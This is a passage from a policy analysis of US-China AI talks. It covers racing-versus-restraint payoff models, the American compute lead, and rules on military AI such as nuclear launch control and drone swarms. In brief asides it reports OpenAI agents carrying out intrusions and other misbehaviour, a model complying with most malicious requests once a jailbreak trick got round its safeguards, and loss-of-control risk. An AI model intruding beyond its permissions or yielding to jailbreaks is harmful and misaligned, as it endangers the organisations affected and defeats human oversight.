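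Washington's actions give this fear a plausible basis. American officials have cited national security to block sales of advanced chips and to blacklist Chinese companies and institutes, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has expertise in AI safety. If the two governments agreed on what makes a model dangerous, Washington could use the definition to press other countries to ban Chinese models. Xiao reports that American officials have already considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. In September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, but in November Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

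Chinese sceptics can also quote Americans. They can point to Bessent's plan to spread American practices around the world and to the argument in Chow's report that talks would reveal China's vulnerabilities.

Beijing is similarly suspicious of American AI. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Each government can therefore cite real measures by the other to justify its own.

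The two sides may also disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. Xiao argues that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats usually regard trust as a precondition for cooperation. On that view, an American offer to inspect first and relax restrictions later has the order backwards. But Beijing does not apply the principle strictly, since it agreed to the incident channel during the chip dispute. Xiao told Yuyuan Tantian that the channel and measures against misuse were in China's interest.

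State-linked media have even asked for a stricter channel than either government has announced. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), on what the November dialogue should discuss, Yuyuan Tantian proposes a common scale of AI risks. It also wants rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report. It calls for China to take a full part in discussions of AI governance. Xiao criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which has let Americans shape much of the agenda by default. Beijing's objections to other people's rules would be more persuasive if it proposed its own.

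### Disagreements within China

Chinese safety researchers are closest in outlook to the Western experts who fear loss of control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), whose contributors include researchers from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a UN-centred system to prevent major global risks. Yet this group shares Chinese officials' complaint that export controls leave less room for cooperation.

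The Foreign Ministry is more concerned with keeping the talks going and broadening support for China's position. When Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", the ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The Chinese government continued to use its own word.

Economic planners mostly want AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University observes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can handle any kind of intellectual task. The documents describe AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts heavy American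 spending on AI has raised productivity much outside the technology industry. People who think this way see no finishing line, so they have less reason to race for superintelligence, but also less reason to sign a treaty against it.

Some companies are more ambitious. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Chinese developers also depend on releasing open models, which cost users a fraction of what American ones do. They defend open releases partly on safety grounds, because network defenders can inspect and modify the models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A rule that delayed or restricted open releases would hurt these companies more than it would hurt most of their American competitors.

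The security services are more pessimistic. In April, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin listed great-power competition over technology among six threats to China, alongside terrorism and espionage. According to Trivium China (2026), he also said the war between Iran, Israel and the United States had shown AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare. An official who believes this will want better military AI, even if diplomats call for restraint.

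The armed forces are the hardest group to assess. Xi wants them basically modernised by 2035 and has told them to speed up "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the military. Official papers call for human control, and purchasing notices show which systems units want. Civilian scholars also publish their views. Qi Haotian of Peking University, for example, writes that neither country is likely to give up a military AI advantage on its own initiative, but Qi does not speak for the generals. No public source shows how far Chinese commanders would trust an AI warning in a crisis, whether they share *Qiushi*'s fears, or whether they could veto a promise made by diplomats.

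Failures are equally hard to learn about. In October, CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on whether Chinese and American AI had reached a turning point, retold a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence analysis had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material and that American forces had prepared to board the ship. Chinese forces may have made similar mistakes, but a Chinese broadcaster would not be free to report them.

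### Two American readings of Beijing's motives

Some Americans think Beijing talks about AI safety to slow the United States down. Bessent came close to this in May when he said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Thorbecke and others believe Beijing's concern is real, and that the difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that safety is not "another name for holding China back".

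| Chinese conduct | Does it fit a plan to slow the leader? | Does it fit real concern? |
|---|---|---|
| No public proposal for a pause or a training limit | No, since these would slow the leader most | Only partly, given the talk of human survival |
| Security assessments for its own chatbots | No, since they slow Chinese companies | Yes, though they also serve censorship |
| A warning to Party readers, in Chinese | Poorly, since Americans were not the main audience | Yes |
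| Powerful open models | Yes, since they undercut American companies | Poorly, since nobody can recall a released model |
| Few published safety tests | Yes | Poorly |
| Agreement to an incident channel | Poorly, since it slows nobody | Yes, if Beijing uses it |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the idea that Beijing plans to slow the leader. A government with that aim would surely support the Western researchers who want a pause, but Party writers reject one. The record better fits a more modest suspicion, that Beijing uses safety talks to gain a say over the rules and loosen the restrictions on its companies. China Economic Net, a state news site, welcomed the September dialogue while arguing that technology and trade barriers hold back both countries' industries. If so, Beijing is trying to catch up, and it could also be sincerely worried about accidents.

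Beijing publishes no budget for frontier safety research that outsiders could compare with its spending on new models, a comparison that would be a good test of how worried it is. The rise in safety papers is encouraging, but publishing a paper is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a release. China's conduct in the talks is also ambiguous. In Geneva its delegation complained about American restrictions, but in September Beijing accepted the channel without any announced concession on chips. A Chinese participant told Yuyuan Tantian that both governments had so little time that they mainly stated their positions and left specific problems for November.

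Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel had already started operating. If so, a report from Beijing about an accident with a Chinese model would be the most convincing sign that its concern is real, because the report would embarrass a Chinese company and help an American rival.

### Whether the nuclear precedent applies

Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons with Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). China has long refused to negotiate limits on its arsenal and says that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. At the start of 2025, China had about 600 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. In 2020, Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms control official, said that China would be happy to join talks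 if the United States came down to China's level.

The type of limit matters a great deal to the weaker side. A freeze or a 50% cut by both sides would leave the United States with six warheads for every Chinese one. An equal ceiling of 600 would require the United States to give up 3,100 warheads and China none. Inspections also worry the weaker side more, because a small force survives partly by hiding. Qi fears that AI will help stronger countries find weaker ones' missiles.

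China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that its position on AI can change. Mao Zedong dismissed President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme as imperialist propaganda, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, accepting rules that protected its position as one of five states allowed to have nuclear weapons.

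Much of this reasoning applies to a country with less compute. Beijing would have good reason to reject a freeze on each country's stock of chips, because it would make the American advantage permanent. It would also hesitate to declare where its chips are, because Washington could use the list to work out which smuggling routes to close and which data centers to target. An equal limit on the size of training runs would suit Beijing better, at least if it were set near the largest runs Chinese companies can already carry out.

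China's nuclear history may be a poor guide to how it would approach limits on AI. A few hundred warheads that survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, so China could stay far behind in numbers and still feel fairly safe. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, second place would offer no such safety, and a Chinese leader who believed this might want a verified limit sooner than the nuclear record suggests. A leader who saw AI as infrastructure would be more likely to wait until China had caught up and could negotiate as an equal. By then, a limit would be much harder to verify if training keeps getting cheaper.

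## Does restraint cost the side that shows it?

A government that holds back on AI while its rival does not may lose a contest it could have won, but if neither holds back, both may suffer a disaster. Much of the debate over an AI agreement is about which danger is greater, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer.

### A model with two states

Suppose each of two states either races to build more powerful AI or holds back. A state that races alone gains w, and the other loses w. If both race, or neither does, nobody gains on anybody. In every case there is some chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, that costs each state L. Let that chance be 2% if neither races, 12% if one does and 20% if both do. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. With w set at 10, each state can expect the following:

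| Outcome for a state | Formula | L = 50 | L = 110 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −0.02L | −1 | −2.2 | −4 |
| It races alone | 10 − 0.12L | 4 | −3.2 | −14 |
| It holds back alone | −10 − 0.12L | −16 | −23.2 | −34 |
| Both race | −0.20L | −10 | −22 | −40 |

At L = 50, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and −1 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets −10 by racing and −16 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get −10 each, when they could have had −1 each by holding back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise alone will not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its word.

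At L = 110, a state should do whatever its rival does. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (−2.2 against −3.2), and racing is better if the rival races (−22 against −23.2). This is a Stag Hunt, in which each state will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Compared with racing, holding back gains a state 1 if its rival also holds back and loses it 1.2 if its rival races, so a state should hold back if it is more than about 55% sure that its rival will (1.2 ÷ 2.2).

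At L = 200, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races (−34, compared with −40 if both race), because the danger added by a second racer outweighs the ground lost by holding back. An agreement would still help a great deal, since a state gets −4 if both hold back and −34 if only it does.

Only the ratio of L to w matters. With these probabilities, racing is always the better choice if L is less than 10 times w, and holding back is always better if L is more than 12.5 times w. Trust matters only between those values, where each state does best by doing what the other does. This range exists because the first state to race adds more risk (10 percentage points) than the second (8). If the second added more, the two states could be in a game of Chicken, in which each would race if it expected the other to hold back, but would hold back if it were certain the other would race. Each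 would then have a reason to insist that it would never slow down.

Trump's officials argue as if L were 50. They think the winner of the race will gain enormously and that companies can manage the accidents. People who want a treaty to prevent superintelligence usually think a catastrophe would cost a country everything, which puts L at 110 or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is closer to their view, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Inspections are most useful at L = 110, where they can assure each country that the other is also holding back. At L = 50, they would need penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

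Supporters of mutual sabotage try to lower w, the prize, instead. If the threat of sabotage cut it from 10 to 4.5, the game would be a Stag Hunt even with L = 50. Advocates of limited cooperation look for precautions with so little downside that a state would want them whatever its rival did. Chinese planners who regard AI as infrastructure probably assign a low value to w, but many of them may also assign a low value to L, so the model does not predict what they would choose.

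Two people can also agree completely about the danger and still disagree about whether to show restraint. At L = 110, someone who thinks the prize is worth 20 should race, and someone who thinks it is worth 5 should hold back whatever the rival does.

### How large the American lead is

The United States leads China by months in model quality. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the gap at six to nine months in November 2026.

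The gap is smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and where Chinese developers lead. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, came third on an independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanford's AI Index had found the two countries' top models only 2.7% apart in the spring (Caixin Global, 2026), but even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

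The American lead in compute is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated its power use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, roughly 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

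The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

Wang puts the ratio for the two countries as a whole at about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The national ratio is lower partly because Chinese companies also use American chips.

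The large American advantage in compute produces a lead of only a few months in models because frontier training uses a fraction of the compute that American companies own. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares China to a manufacturer with fewer and older factories, which can still make a competitive product but can't make as many or try as many designs. Distillation narrows the gap further. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. It argues that China can do so for now, but projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030.

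The compute lead should therefore last some years unless Washington allows large chip sales to China. Epoch AI calculates that by 2028 Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much advanced memory as China makes for it and still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output. But the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The lead in models is less secure, because it has not exceeded 14 months since 2023 and a single Chinese release can remove much of it.

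### Whether winning would bring lasting power

A lead of a few months is worth racing for only if the leader can turn it into a permanent advantage. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, casts doubt on whether the leader can do this. Supporters of a race expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else.

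Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare AI capability to a staircase. Supporters of a race seem to assume that at some step, a country gains power over a rival one step below. But perhaps a country on step 30 can dominate a rival on step 15, but not one on step 29. In that case, a country would need a very long lead, and a rival has several ways to prevent one. It can copy the leader's models through distillation or steal them outright. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would reliably stop a determined state. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centers.

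Military power also depends on things that better software does not quickly provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Ding and Dafoe thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. An army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

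By contrast, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on American and Chinese AI, argues that a government could deploy a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones "in weeks, not years". Its best example is Anthropic's own model Mythos Preview, which the makers of the Firefox browser used to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American networks before anyone had repaired them.

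The example shows that a few months' lead can matter a great deal in cyber operations, but not that the advantage would last, since the flaws in Firefox are now repaired. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

The most plausible route from a short lead to a permanent one is the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such runaway progress would also make it harder for anyone to keep control, and a country can use a decisive advantage only if it controls the systems that provide it. This is a good reason to expect w and L to rise together, since the scenario that makes winning most valuable also makes it more likely that nobody wins. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

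### What experts say about the risk of catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while Hinton's estimate of the chance of a complete loss of control is 10% to 20%.

These figures are for the total risk, but a government deciding whether to race needs to know how much racing would add to it. If holding back reduced the danger by only one percentage point instead of ten, L would have to be 100 times w, rather than ten times, for mutual restraint to be better than racing alone. Someone who expects human extinction might accept that ratio, but a government worried about a bad but survivable accident would not.

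The evidence that haste adds to the risk is partly theoretical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also note that a test for dangerous abilities is of little use to a company that cannot risk stopping when a model fails it. Better safety techniques would not remove every danger, because even a perfectly obedient AGI could help a small group seize power or frighten a rival into a preventive war.

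The accidents of 2026 are more direct evidence. Parrack lists a series of intrusions by OpenAI's agents and reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour. But these incidents don't show that competition with China was to blame, because OpenAI's closest competitors are American and the companies would still be racing each other if China held back.

### From a dilemma to a Stag Hunt

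Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their conclusions in their own payoff tables, where only the order of the numbers matters. They start with a Prisoner's Dilemma and change one payoff at a time.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
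| Winning may not bring lasting power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The argument begins with the risks, but adding them to the payoff table doesn't change a state's best choice. After the second step the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a worse outcome. After the third, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Only the last step makes the game a Stag Hunt, and that step depends on a judgment that cooperation would reduce the dangers and perhaps make war less likely.

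The argument would be stronger if it also subtracted something for the danger that a lone racer creates, since the racer would not escape an accident it caused. In the model with w and L, that danger accounts for most of the result, because racing alone raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 12%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic to treat a rival as certain to race regardless, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. They leave open whether a state should race against a rival that really was certain to. In 2025 they wrote that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment and developers' open release of many models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds Chinese developers competing along other lines. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that so far only Washington seemed to be promoting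 the story of a race to superintelligence.

Some of the evidence that Beijing has not fully committed to an AI race is weakening. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private, and Z.ai's plan for a "fully self-training" model looks much like an attempt to reach the frontier. Still, if Beijing has not fully committed, it is more likely to reciprocate American restraint than a rival already developing AI as fast as it could.

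### The case for building a longer lead

Anthropic makes the strongest case on the other side, although it doesn't address Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum directly. It argues that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one because companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. A country that is well ahead has time to test its models properly. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with Chinese experts would go best from that position.

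The essay supports its concern about Chinese models by citing CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese developers take less care, a race that China leads is more dangerous than one that America leads.

Anthropic's view changes the probabilities in the model. Suppose a country with a comfortable lead could race with a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 12%. At L = 110, racing alone would bring 10 − 0.05 × 110 = 4.5, while mutual restraint would still bring −2.2. The leader should then race even though it takes the danger seriously. The argument also does not depend on American companies rushing, since slowing China down does not require them to skip any tests.

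But the lead makes people safer only if the leader gives up part of it. A company 18 months ahead must at some point stop for several months while its rivals gain on it, and a government that has called the lead decisive will find reasons not to allow this. The target is also ambitious, since even the lower end of Anthropic's range is close to the longest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Beijing would also see the United States trying to make the gap permanent, which is the situation most likely to provoke sabotage. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it would profit from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors.

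### Why a lead makes a state more able to negotiate and less willing

The country in front has less to fear if the other breaks its promise. If the United States is seven months ahead and pauses for three while China continues, it should still be four months ahead, provided nobody steals its models during the pause. Parrack argues that the American lead in compute allows even more restraint. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast once AI systems do much of the work. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and running models for customers.

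Slowing down might not even lose time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for a slower pace. This is a serious answer to the claim that restraint means defeat, although it depends on the two sides' models staying roughly equal in quality. Having nine times as many AI workers is a large advantage if they are as good as the rival's, but it may be of little use if the rival has a model that can do something they can't. China could also pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

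The same lead makes the United States less inclined to stop. If L = 110 and Washington expects to win 80% of the races that both sides enter, its payoff from a mutual race rises from −22 to −16, because it now expects to gain 6 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If it holds back and China does not, it still gets −23.2, so misplaced trust lowers its payoff by 7.2 instead of 1.2. It should now hold back only if it is about 88% sure that China will too, compared with 55% when the two were level.

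China's position moves the other way. Its payoff from a mutual race falls to −28, below the −23.2 it gets by holding back alone, so it should hold back whatever Washington does. If the Americans knew that Chinese leaders saw it this way, they could safely hold back too. The weaker side's fear of losing would then make an agreement possible, but only if Beijing took the risk of catastrophe as seriously as it does in the model.

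American officials have drawn both conclusions. Bessent credits the American lead for the talks and doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). In September, Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said that winning would itself help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Bessent was defending a dialogue that requires the United States to give up almost nothing, while Trump was rejecting measures that might slow American companies.

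The American lead in computing power is probably more useful in bargaining than the lead in models. A rival can copy a model within months, but it cannot copy a chip industry. The US government could therefore slow its best AI laboratories for a while and still have most of its advantage if the agreement failed.

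## Which military uses of AI will either side restrict?

A government can limit what its armed forces do with AI without slowing the companies that develop it. The United States and China have agreed on one such limit, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent says they also agreed in Shenzhen on a looser limit for other major military actions. Armed forces want AI for most other purposes because it is fast, and neither government has been willing to give up much of that speed.

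### Why nuclear launch came first

The Lima statement required neither side to change its plans. It matched existing American policy, and Xi had no evident reason to let a computer make a decision that he would otherwise make himself.

Both sides would also lose little by waiting for a human to order nuclear retaliation, because enough submarines and mobile launchers would survive a surprise attack for a leader to take an hour to decide. An automatic system would save that hour, but a fault in its software could start a war.

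Neither country needs inspectors to check the other's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because cheating would gain either side so little. If China secretly let a computer launch its missiles, American submarines would be no easier to find. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, and Moscow kept it largely secret. Americans had reason to fear a malfunction, but Perimeter would not have helped Moscow disarm the United States.

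"Human control" can mean that a machine waits for a person's approval before it acts (a human *in the loop*) or that it acts unless a person stops it (a human *on the loop*). Hardly anyone proposes the second arrangement for nuclear launch, but governments can still disagree about how many steps need a human. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review kept a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, while the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself.

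A false alarm in September 1983 shows why the difference matters. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. A government could replace an officer in Petrov's role with an AI system without breaking the Lima statement, because that officer does not decide whether to launch. The leader would still make that decision, but might have only minutes to act on a warning that no human had checked.

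Several analysts wanted Trump and Xi to widen the Lima commitment when they met in May 2026. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the commitment had shown major powers could agree on this subject, and that the two sides could next discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wanted experts from both governments to discuss AI in nuclear operations. Neither government has announced such talks.

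### Where speed is the advantage

AI could make early warning safer. If software sorts radar and satellite data faster than a human crew, a leader has more time to think. China has particular reason to want this, since the Pentagon believes it is moving toward a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before they can be destroyed. But a faster system also delivers false alarms faster, and a crew that trusts it may not question them as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

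Similar reasoning applies to decision aids, which suggest options to a commander. A tired staff may overlook a good option that a model would find. But the models in the nuclear tests by Jensen and colleagues often gave different answers to the same question, and a commander who asks only once would not notice.

Armed forces already use AI heavily in targeting. The South China Morning Post reported in May that the American military was using it extensively in the war with Iran. A typical system searches images, ranks possible targets and matches each with a weapon, and an officer then approves the strike. This keeps a human in the loop, but an officer who approves 100 targets in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting these steps should count as a weapon system in its own right. Current rules for weapons may not cover the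 software because it doesn't fire anything itself.

Drone swarms contain too many drones for a human to steer each one. On 30 September 2026, six days after Xi's visit to the White House, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring American drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress is pushing in the same direction. The annual defence bill has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

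Cyber operations are the least promising area for restraint. Both countries conduct them secretly, so neither could easily admit what it was giving up. The May summit did not resolve the dispute over Chinese hacking, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Trump's comments afterwards seemed to equate the two countries' conduct.

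### What the American rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase does not require a human to approve each shot. American diplomats said at a UN meeting in Geneva in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, since the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where to send a weapon and for how long. When the current version came out, a Pentagon official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

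The directive instead requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers, why it granted them and how long it expects them to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

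On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The memorandum says that the new version must respect "the chain of command" but does not mention human judgment. It also says that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Five months later, Bessent reported that China had agreed to keep humans involved.

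Trump's memorandum may also have weakened the American rule on AI in nuclear decisions. It cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. Trump ordered new guidance and a classified annex, either of which could restore the ban, but the public cannot tell whether either does.

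Congress has not yet banned the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. The defence law for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it does not prohibit anything. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the draft left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. So senators, too, found it easier to restrict the launch decision than the steps before it.

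The same draft would clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. But Liang notes that the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and that the testing office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a version negotiated with the House on 8 December, without saying in its announcement which AI provisions had survived.

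### China's narrower ban

China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its papers for those talks describe the weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon would:

- be lethal;
- operate without human control through its entire mission;
- be impossible to stop once started;
- kill indiscriminately;
- learn by itself until it exceeded what humans expected of it.

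On the usual reading, the ban covers only weapons with all five features, and few generals would want such a weapon. The ban would allow a swarm that chose its own targets if it either had a working off switch or could tell soldiers from civilians.

The American definition covers far more weapons than the Chinese one, but the directive bans none of them. China would ban a class of weapons that probably nobody is building. If the two governments negotiated a ban on "autonomous weapons", each could agree to it under its own definition and keep every system it had planned. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds that even Americans routinely confuse weapons that need an operator to choose the target with those that an operator only supervises.

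### Who has endorsed the international texts

Governments have produced four main international texts on responsible military AI since 2023, none of them binding. Three came from a series of summits, and the United States led the fourth, the Political Declaration.

| Text | Date | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
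| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

China supported the Call to Action partly because it asked for little beyond further discussion. The Political Declaration is more practical. Its endorsers promise to review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first US draft, in February 2023, also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that sentence.

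The Seoul text restored the commitment to human control over nuclear weapons in its broad American form, which covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that execute it. China did not endorse the text, but two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower sentence covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the broader wording, or simply to a document drawn up mainly by American allies. If it objected to the wording, a bilateral agreement on early warning will be much harder to reach than the one on launch.

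The United States, like China, stayed out of the text agreed at A Coruña, in Spain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Without the two leading AI powers, the text had little influence over the forces most likely to use swarms against each other.

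### A swarm defending a ship near Taiwan

Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan and a nearby American destroyer carries a swarm of small interceptor drones. Sixty Chinese drones approach from 20 kilometres away at 50 metres a second, so they will arrive in 400 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each target, the ship can intercept 40 and the other 20 will get through. Against missiles flying at 300 metres a second from 27 kilometres away, the officer would have time for nine approvals.

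The captain will therefore want to let the swarm choose its own targets. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, requires only that a human be involved, and any of at least four people could meet that requirement.

| Person | Involvement | When | Possible against 60 drones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | Approves the rules for self-defence | Days before | Yes |
| Captain | Switches the swarm to automatic | Minutes before | Yes |
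| Watch officer | Can stop the swarm | During the attack | Yes, while the radio link works |
| Operator | Approves each target | Seconds before each hit | Only for the first 40 |

On a loose reading, the admiral's approval is enough. The American directive sets a higher standard, but it would still allow the swarm to work automatically under the watch officer's supervision. It would also exempt the swarm from senior review, because the swarm defends a crewed ship against objects rather than people. China's ban would not apply either. Navies have long accepted this much autonomy at close range. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and Chinese warships carry similar guns.

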